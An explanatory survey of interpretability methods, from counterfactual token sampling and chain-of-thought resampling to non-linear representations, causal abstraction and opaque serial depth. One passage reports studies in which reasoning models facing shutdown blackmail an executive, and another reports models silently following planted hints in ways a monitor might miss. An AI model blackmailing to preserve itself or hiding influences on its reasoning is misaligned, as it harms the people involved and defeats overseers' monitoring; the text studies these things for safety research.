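Two samplers can produce the same probabilities and still give different counterfactuals. The simplest alternative draws one number per token, as in the first example of sampling, where any draw between 0.44 and 0.77 gave "the". Suppose the draw is 0.75, and an intervention lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.30 and scales the others up in proportion. The probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to about 0.41, but its interval now ends at 0.71, so the same draw gives "your" even though "the" has become more likely.

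Gumbel-max never does this. "The" had already scored higher than "your" and "that", its odds relative to them haven't changed, and its odds relative to "all" have improved, so it is chosen again. Researchers call this property counterfactual stability. It is an assumption about what "the same luck" means, though it seems a sensible one. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities alone can't determine whether it is correct. If a program samples with the Gumbel-max method, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues say PyTorch's default sampler does, the counterfactual is a fact about that program. If the sampler is unknown, the counterfactual is one reasonable reconstruction.

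Inferring the noise from a text also biases new text towards the original wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this inference always raises the probability of the observed token. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) makes use of the effect, using the recovered noise to control how closely a new text resembles a reference text.

### Resampling the reasoning

Researchers can also study the distribution of possible continuations instead of individual texts. This is easy to set up for an ordinary language model, because the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far. Researchers can cut an answer off at any point, have the model finish it many times, and count the final answers. Comparing the counts from just before and just after a word shows how much that word changed the probability of each final answer.

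In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) estimated how the odds of GPT-3.5's possible final answers change from token to token. They started from one answer and, at each position, identified the alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They generated 30 continuations from each alternative and weighted the final answers by that token's probability. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the odds.

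In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia" (for Mia Sara), and after that nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer. Anyone who looked only at the end of the text would have concluded that the wrong answer had been nearly certain from the start. Such forks, where one token changes the likely answer, appeared in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, but in none of the answers about coin flips. Some occurred at tokens that looked trivial, such as an opening parenthesis.

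#### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of sentences rather than tokens. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they used only the continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning. They defined the original sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

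Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those in which it calculated. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. This sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19.

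An older test interrupts the model and forces it to answer. This test missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence set off. Across all the texts, the older test ranked calculations highest. Forcing an answer shows what the model could already conclude, while resampling shows where it was likely to end up.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to a given sentence and measured the effect on each sentence that followed. The results had a weak positive correlation with those from resampling, averaging 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling also includes indirect ones.

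#### Ideas that come back

If researchers remove a sentence, the model may make the same point two sentences later, which can make an important idea look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again each time the idea returned. They counted the attempts needed to keep the idea out, then measured how the outcome changed when it was absent from the whole text.

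Researchers applied resampling to a well-known test scenario in which a model about to be shut down can blackmail the executive responsible. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "my survival comes first", disappeared after about one to four resampling attempts. Removing them barely changed the outcome, with a KL divergence of around 0.001 to 0.003. A shift of 3 percentage points from a probability of 50% gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects.

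This result is evidence against reading those self-preservation statements as the motive. The models could still have had such a motive, because resampling tests only the effect of the words, and Macar and colleagues note that the activations could hold something the words don't express.

The same study casts doubt on experiments in which researchers write their own sentences into a model's chain of thought. Sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on average when they were handwritten or copied from other models. When the researchers instead sampled many sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning, some reduced blackmail by up to 100%. An inserted sentence apparently has little effect if the model would never have written it, so a weak result from a handwritten edit is poor evidence that the reasoning text doesn't matter.

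Resampling can even detect an influence that the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved each one's opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, so a monitor looking for one false sentence might not find any.

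#### What resampling costs

Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyse one GPT-3.5 answer, at a cost of around $2. Analysing longer reasoning takes far more tokens. The texts in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, and a continuation from a random point is perhaps half as long. With 144 sentences and 100 continuations from each, one chain of thought requires roughly 30 million tokens.

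This still gives only moderate precision. Comparing 100 continuations with 100 others is the unpaired experiment from earlier, with a standard error of 7.1 points at even odds. Sharing noise between the two groups would probably help little, because their texts differ from the first sentence onwards. A claim about one sentence therefore needs a large effect or more samples, while findings about a whole category of sentences are more reliable because they average over many comparisons.

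Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, looked for ways to reduce computation by generating 1.77 billion tokens from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 questions. Sampling noise fell with the square root of the number of samples, as theory predicts, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. With hundreds of samples, the odds changed smoothly except at a few sharp forks. Many of the small jumps in analyses that use fewer samples are therefore sampling noise rather than features of the model.

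The odds mostly change smoothly from one position to the next, so neighbouring positions can share data. On one of the models, a statistical method that pooled data this way in the stretches between forks made 30 samples about as informative as 100. But it didn't help at large forks, and it was slightly worse than the raw data at the largest ones, which an auditor would most want to locate precisely. For now, resampling is practical for studying selected incidents after the fact. Macar and colleagues also consider it better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

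### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network draws new weights for each run, and its prediction is the average over many draws. To explain a prediction, researchers can fix one draw, score how much each input feature contributed (an attribution), and repeat this for many draws. This gives each feature a distribution of scores.

The spread of a feature's scores matters as much as their average. Suppose that in a loan model, a person's age scores +0.2 in half the draws and −0.2 in the other half, while their postcode scores 0 in all of them. Both features average zero, but the postcode consistently has no effect, whereas age has an effect whose direction the training data didn't settle.

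If the draws disagree strongly about the prediction itself, explaining the average prediction may be less useful than explaining the disagreement. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, introduced a method that searches for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model more certain. It minimises

$$\mathcal{H}(y \mid x) + d(x, x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the original input, $x$ is the changed one, $\mathcal{H}$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. The distance adds up the absolute changes to all the features, which favours altering only a few.

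If the search could change the input freely, it might find meaningless noise that makes the model confident. CLUE therefore uses a variational autoencoder trained on the same kind of data. It encodes the original input, then for at most 35 steps decodes the code into an input, measures the network's uncertainty about that input, and adjusts the code to lower the total. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, the result can be a similar digit with its lower part corrected, which indicates that the lower part caused the uncertainty.

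CLUE can produce different explanations from different starting points, and a single explanation may miss some causes of the uncertainty. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to produce sets of explanations, as well as summaries that cover many inputs. The method also depends on the autoencoder's model of realistic inputs. It explains the model's confidence, but a more certain prediction may still be wrong.

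### When the method itself is random

An interpretability method can give different results from run to run even if the model makes no random draws. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, showed this for circuit discovery, which looks for the small set of connections in a network that produce a given behaviour. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple language tasks. For each combination of model and task, they resampled the original examples to create 100 datasets and ran the search on each.

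Méloux and colleagues measured the agreement between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. The score averaged 0.561, and two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their connections. Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with a score of 0.799. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 under resampling.

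Some of the instability comes from the approximations that make the search computationally feasible. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied across inputs by about half its average size. Estimates from attribution patching often varied by more than their average size.

The choice of settings mattered even more in some cases. On a task about comparing years, two configurations of the same method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The reported overlap of 0.086 means that they shared only three connections. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs, so a test of how well each reproduces the model's behaviour could not have shown which to believe, if either. The overlap score may exaggerate the problem because it counts marginal and essential connections equally. A stable core could remain while the marginal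 connections change.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because their training starts from random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hu, Jiang and colleagues in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), found that individual features can be unstable across independently trained autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. In the same way, one person can describe positions on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far north-east and north-west, but both pairs of directions cover the same plane. An auditor can therefore trust a finding that some information lies in a certain subspace more than a claim that one numbered feature represents it.

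When a model is stochastic, its explanations vary because of randomness in both the model and the explanation method. Researchers can separate the two by saving several runs of the model and applying the method to each run many times, with new method seeds or resampled data. The variation within a run comes from the method, and the variation between the runs' averages comes from the model (given enough repeats). The two variances add, so if a component's importance score has a standard deviation of 0.5 overall and 0.3 within a run, the standard deviation due to the model is $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2} = 0.4$. A researcher who changed every seed at once would measure only the 0.5 and might attribute all of it to the model.

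## Information stored in non-linear form

Saving the noise makes a run repeatable, but the activations may still hold information in a form that standard tools can't read. Most of those tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which treats an activation vector as a sum

$$x = f_1v_1 + f_2v_2 + \dots + f_nv_n.$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction representing one concept, and $f_i$ is the length along that direction, which gives the concept's strength. For any given input, most strengths are zero.

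Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which networks store all features linearly, from a weak version, in which they store some features linearly. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because failing to find linear features in one model or layer doesn't rule them out in others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges a strong version almost certainly false for transformers, but finds plenty of evidence that features such as sentiment and refusal correspond roughly to linear directions.

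A weighted sum can't always read back a feature that is stored linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formalizes this distinction between linear storage and linear readout. Suppose a network stores three concepts as three different directions in a plane. Any two of these directions span the plane, so a weighted sum that gives zero for both gives zero everywhere. Any linear reading of the third concept therefore picks up interference from at least one of the others. This interference can be tolerable if few concepts are active at once.

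Of the tools described earlier, sparse autoencoders depend on information being stored linearly, while linear probes and the logit lens depend on it being linearly readable. Steering strengthens a concept by adding a multiple of $v_i$ to an activation, which works only if the rest of the network responds to the addition as it would to the concept itself. Researchers who patch only part of an activation usually assume linearity too, because they choose a linear subspace to patch.

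### Circles and other curves

If a network stored the days of the week in order along a single direction, Sunday and Monday would be far apart even though they are consecutive. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and checked whether each cloud of points could be split into simpler features. They considered a cloud irreducible if no rotation separated it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days and months lay on circles in calendar order.

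The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. They fitted a circle with day number $\alpha$ at $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7, \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$, moved the starting day to another point on it, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the models' preferred answer almost as much as patching the entire layer.

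A circle is only a mild exception to the hypothesis. It lies in a flat plane, so two weighted sums give a day's coordinates. A linear probe can also pick out one day. A weighted sum along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the rest, so a cut-off of 0.8 isolates Monday. Engels and colleagues accept that such features are linear in this sense, and call them non-linear only because one dimension isn't enough.

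Steering in a straight line is a bigger problem. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from the activations for any of the days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) compares straight paths with paths along a fitted curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. For weekdays, the outputs' deviation from those the model produces without steering was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the deviation was on average 2.8 times lower on the curve.

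*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes similar damage when a model's output is a normal distribution. Steering its mean from 300 to 500 in a straight line also made the distribution much wider, while following the curve of the model's representations mostly preserved its shape.

Curved steering takes more preparation, because Wurgaft and colleagues need labelled examples of each day to fit their curve. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learn distances between activations from the model's output probabilities, so they don't need to label individual prompts. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a non-linear version of principal component analysis, which may slow the generation of each token. The paper tests this method on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

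#### What lies between the days

Finding the seven weekdays on a circle doesn't show that the points between them have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle stores time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved a weekday's activation in Llama 3.1 8B halfway to the next day and asked the model for a time of day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", shifted the weekday's activation about as much as phrases about time.

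Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle of weekdays at layer 2 and found that the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly in between. They argue that Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes because those experiments steered at layer 28, close to the output. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. But weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature could behave differently.

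A circle also doesn't show how a model calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) finds that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating six steps around the circle of months. When the researchers patched activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, the model tended to answer February. When they patched activations from month questions into sums, it gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The addition happened around layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably detect the answer's circle until layers 22 to 25. These results are compatible with the experiment by Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day and not the later calculation, but they weaken their suggestion that the circles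 are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve with a few features that span its subspace, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In practice, autoencoders mix the two, so inspecting features one at a time is unlikely to reveal the curve. This may also be one reason features differ between training runs, since many sets of short stretches can cover the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues recover some of the lost structure by grouping features that tend to fire together or to exclude each other.

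### Storing a sequence by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that departs further from the hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep a single memory vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them from memory. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 numbers in memory, repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences exactly, and larger ones repeated nearly all of them.

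The small networks gave each token the same direction wherever it occurred and used its size to mark its position. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and they have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in positions one, two and three. The sequence ABA then puts $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$ in the A direction. All eight sequences, in order of that amount, are:

| Sequence | Amount of A | Second token |
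| --- | --- | --- |
| BBB | 0 | B |
| BBA | 0.01 | B |
| BAB | 0.1 | A |
| BAA | 0.11 | A |
| ABB | 1 | B |
| ABA | 1.01 | B |
| AAB | 1.1 | A |
| AAA | 1.11 | A |

The amount of B is always 1.11 minus the amount of A, so it adds no information. A linear probe can only choose one cut-off in this list, which is enough to read the first token but not the second. The network instead outputs the largest token, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which leaves the next token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time.

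To test this explanation, the researchers edited the memory and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. Two of their methods assumed linear storage, one with a separate subspace for each token and the other with one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The onion method replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of edits that worked.

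| Numbers in memory | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Onion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Linear methods alone would have missed the information stored in the smallest networks. A generic non-linear probe that had to predict the whole sequence at once also failed at size 64, while a probe designed to peel off one token at a time was 98% accurate. The researchers thought of the onion code after noticing that the GRU's input gates closed gradually over the sequence.

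These are small networks on an artificial task, and the larger ones had linear codes. The onion code also suits only information that a network reads in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models could face similar pressure, because these models pack many features into limited dimensions, but did not test this.

The right-hand column shows that onion edits also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, even though those networks give each token its own subspace. An edit can therefore succeed even if the explanation behind it is not the best description of the network. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion method can imitate the larger networks' gates closely enough to make the edits work.

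### Did the network compute it, or did the probe?

XOR is a simple example of this problem. Suppose a layer holds two bits, $a$ and $b$, and a researcher wants to know whether the network has computed $a \oplus b$. By the earlier proof, no linear probe can read it from $a$ and $b$, but a non-linear probe as small as the two-unit ReLU network can. That probe would be right every time even if the network had only copied its inputs, so its success can't show whether the network or the probe computed XOR.

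Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello that seemed to store stone colours non-linearly, because linear probes could tell black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Linear probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The network had a linear code for whose stone it was, and colour is the XOR of that feature and whose turn it is. A strong enough non-linear probe could have read the colours and hidden this simpler explanation.

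### Testing for an algorithm

Causal abstraction is an attempt to settle such questions with interventions. A researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

For example, suppose a network outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1. One possible algorithm computes $v = a \oplus b$ and then outputs $v \oplus c$. An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the base with $v$ set to its value from the source. With base (0, 1, 1) and source (1, 1, 0), the base's $v$ is 1 and its output is 0. The source's $v$ is 0, so after the swap the algorithm outputs $0 \oplus 1 = 1$. If the network follows this algorithm, patching the part that stores $v$ should also change its output from 0 to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such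 tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The researcher still has to find the part that stores $v$, which may be spread over many units. An alignment map $\phi$ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables, with separate ones reserved for each variable of the algorithm. The researcher applies $\phi$ to both runs, copies the variables reserved for $v$ from source to base, undoes $\phi$ and runs the rest of the network. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to choose the $\phi$ that gives the best agreement. The standard version assumes linear storage because it allows only rotations and reflections of the activation space, although the definition of causal abstraction also permits non-linear maps.

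Without a limit, the test can be empty. Suppose the layer only holds copies of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the map is

$$\phi(a, b, c) = (a \oplus b,\; b,\; c).$$

The map $\phi$ is invertible, because $(a \oplus b) \oplus b = a$. It turns the base (0, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1). Copying the source's $v$ gives (0, 1, 1), and undoing $\phi$ gives (1, 1, 1), for which the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs, even though only the map, not the layer, computes $a \oplus b$. A different map, $(a, b \oplus c, c)$, would also perfectly match the same layer to an algorithm that starts with $b \oplus c$.

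### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is a general problem. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly matched to any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
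- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a place and leave at least one unit per layer free.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but existing language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

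In outline, the proof uses the map as a giant lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the activation determines the input and therefore the correct value of every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map returns an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the assumption about outputs ensures that one exists. The proof guarantees a match only for swaps that use values real inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers use in practice.

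A lookup table that exists in theory may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, Juana. The algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The non-linear map was an invertible network of up to eight layers, applied to the model's middle layer.

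The map reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map evidently learned enough about the task, and about how the random layers above respond, to find activations that produced the right name.

Another experiment used a small network that checks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the proposed variables became much harder to find in the third layer, as earlier work had reported. This difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps. However, the maps failed for an algorithm that had to copy the whole first input, where accuracy stayed around 50%, probably because the map was too small.

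Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss information that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for, whether or not the network uses it.

### Possible ways out

The most direct response is to limit the map's complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training, while the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear accuracy therefore seems to reflect what the model has learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may also learn part of the task, and the researchers say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Allowing only linear maps would also have missed the onion codes.

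It may be better to limit the map to a narrow non-linear form chosen for a reason, as Csordás and colleagues did after examining the gates. Researchers can also report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity. In Pythia, for example, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, which a single score would not show. Researchers still have no principled way to decide when a map is too complex.

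Testing on unseen inputs catches maps that have memorised their examples. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map worked on new sentences but failed when they contained names absent from its training data. Ordinary held-out data would not have revealed this, so the test inputs need to differ from the training data in ways that matter for the task. Even a strict test can't rule out a map that does the computation itself. The XOR map above follows a general rule, so it works on every input, including unseen ones.

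Another check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, a control also used in studies of latent reasoning. If the copy scores as high, the result is not evidence of anything training achieved. This check would have immediately shown that the 100% scores did not depend on training. If the trained network scores higher, training made the variable easier to extract, but the network may still not compute it in the proposed way. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models even scored lower than their random versions, perhaps because late training had confined their activations to fewer directions.

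Researchers can also avoid fitting a map to activations and take apart the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads one direction ($v_c$) and writes to another ($u_c$). For each input, small trained functions give every piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by

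$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. Training rewards pieces that add up to the original weights, outputs that survive this random weakening, and low importance scores. The result is a set of pieces that the network needs for a given input.

This removes the freedom that makes unrestricted alignment maps uninformative, because nobody chooses an algorithm in advance and the pieces must reproduce the network's weights. It also doesn't require activations to be sums of concept directions. But someone still has to work out what the pieces do together, and the pieces may pass information to each other in a code as hard to interpret as the onion representation. The importance functions are also non-linear, so a complicated one could hide part of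 the logic in its choice of pieces. The 2025 experiments used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers largely knew beforehand, so they could check the results. Large networks don't allow this check, though some designs, such as bilinear layers, make the weights easier to analyse directly.

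## Measuring serial computation that leaves no readable trace

An onion code is hard to read even at a single moment. A separate problem is that a network can compute between readable moments, and how much it can compute depends mainly on how many non-linear steps it takes in a row.

The shape of each step matters much less. For example, the graph of the XOR network's output against the sum $s$ of its inputs, between $s = 0$ and $s = 2$, is a single peak made of two straight pieces. Doubling the output and feeding it back in as a new $s$ gives a graph with two peaks and four pieces. After ten passes, the graph has 1,024 pieces, from only 20 ReLU units. A single layer would need 1,023 units to produce the same graph, because each unit adds at most one bend. A smooth activation function would round the corners, but most of the complexity comes from the repetition.

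Some tasks also require many steps in sequence. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) tested whether two-layer transformers could work out the final order of five objects from their starting order and a list of shuffles. After 40,000 training steps, an ordinary transformer could handle up to 6 shuffles and did no better than guessing on 12 or more. A nearly identical model that fed its output probabilities back into its first layer at each position solved every length up to 16, the longest in its training data.

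An ordinary transformer can save steps by combining shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, so that 16 shuffles take four rounds. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of shuffles, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list.

### What fits through a token

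The ordinary transformer could also solve longer lists by writing down the order after each shuffle, because written tokens are the only way it can pass a result back to its first layer. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the activations an ordinary transformer keeps from earlier tokens "depth-frozen", because a result from layer 20 is available only to the layers above it.

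A token carries little information. Each token in Google's Gemma 3 models comes from a vocabulary of 262,144 ($2^{18}$), so it carries at most 18 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, about as many as 3,641 tokens can carry.

The vector's usable capacity is smaller than that. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for single input vectors that would make an unmodified language model reproduce a given text. Llama 3.1 8B, which uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from one vector. But the model could have guessed many of those tokens without the vector, which supplied only about 4,500 to 4,900 bits, or 7% of its storage. This is still more than 250 times the limit for a token. The search ran separately for each text, so the vectors that models produce in normal use may hold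 less.

A narrow channel can still carry a private code if the model writes enough tokens. Training makes this less likely because it normally can't adjust tokens directly. It uses gradients, which estimate how a small change to each weight would affect the result. A small change in the logits either leaves the sampled token unchanged or replaces it with another, so there is no gradual effect to measure. (Gumbel-softmax gets around this by softening the choice, but language models don't normally use it.) Reinforcement learning can still reward whole texts, so tokens may drift from their ordinary meanings. But it mostly searches among texts the model might already have written, whereas gradients can reshape a vector into whatever is most useful to the next step.

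Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer has neither of these limits. At each step, it combines the new token with the top-layer vector from the previous step and feeds the result into the bottom layer. Gradients pass back through those vectors during training. With or without this feedback, a 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. In an ordinary model, that sequence has to pass through a written token every 60 layers, while in the full-bandwidth model it can run from start to finish in vectors as the model writes text.

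### Counting the longest unreadable path

Opaque serial depth measures this difference. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) defined it without counting layers, because it isn't clear what a layer is. Normalisation, for instance, could be a layer of its own or part of another one.

They instead use circuits, a standard tool of complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates, connected by wires that each carry one number and never form a loop. Two kinds of gates are allowed:

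- associative operations on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication and taking the larger of the two
- functions of one number that consist of smooth pieces, such as ReLU.

The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so making a circuit wider adds little to its running time. Adding up $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps (rounded up), because the circuit can add them in pairs.

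Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, and the depth of a network is that of the shallowest one:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ is a circuit that computes $f$ and $P$ is a path through it. The size of $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table could make a deep network look shallow.

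Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because each sum over eight numbers takes one more step than a sum over four. Adding a third hidden layer of four units instead would raise it to 13, with fewer units than the widened network.

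To measure opaque serial depth, an analyst marks certain nodes in the circuit as interpretable, always including the model's inputs and final outputs. For each interpretable node, the analyst finds the depth of the computation that produces it from other interpretable nodes. The largest of these depths is the opaque serial depth. If every written token counts as interpretable, a transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, however long its chain of thought is.

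Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 serial steps. In 22 of its 26 layers, each token can attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. In the other four, each token can attend to the full text of up to 32,768 tokens, and each layer takes 181 steps. Reading in a token and producing the next one adds 48 steps. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a depth of 11,662, so it is only 2.6 times as deep as the 1B model, with 27 times as many parameters.

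The same method shows how depth grows in other designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of activations per token in each layer, $T$ the number of tokens and $K$ the number of reasoning steps. The notation $O(\dots)$ means that depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer that reasons in readable text | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
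| Recurrent network, which passes a state from token to token | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Transformer with a continuous chain of thought | $O(LK(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Model with an unreadable long-term memory | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a recurrent network, a path can go up through the layers and also across every token, so doubling the length of a long text roughly doubles the depth. Doubling the length adds only a few steps per layer in an ordinary transformer.

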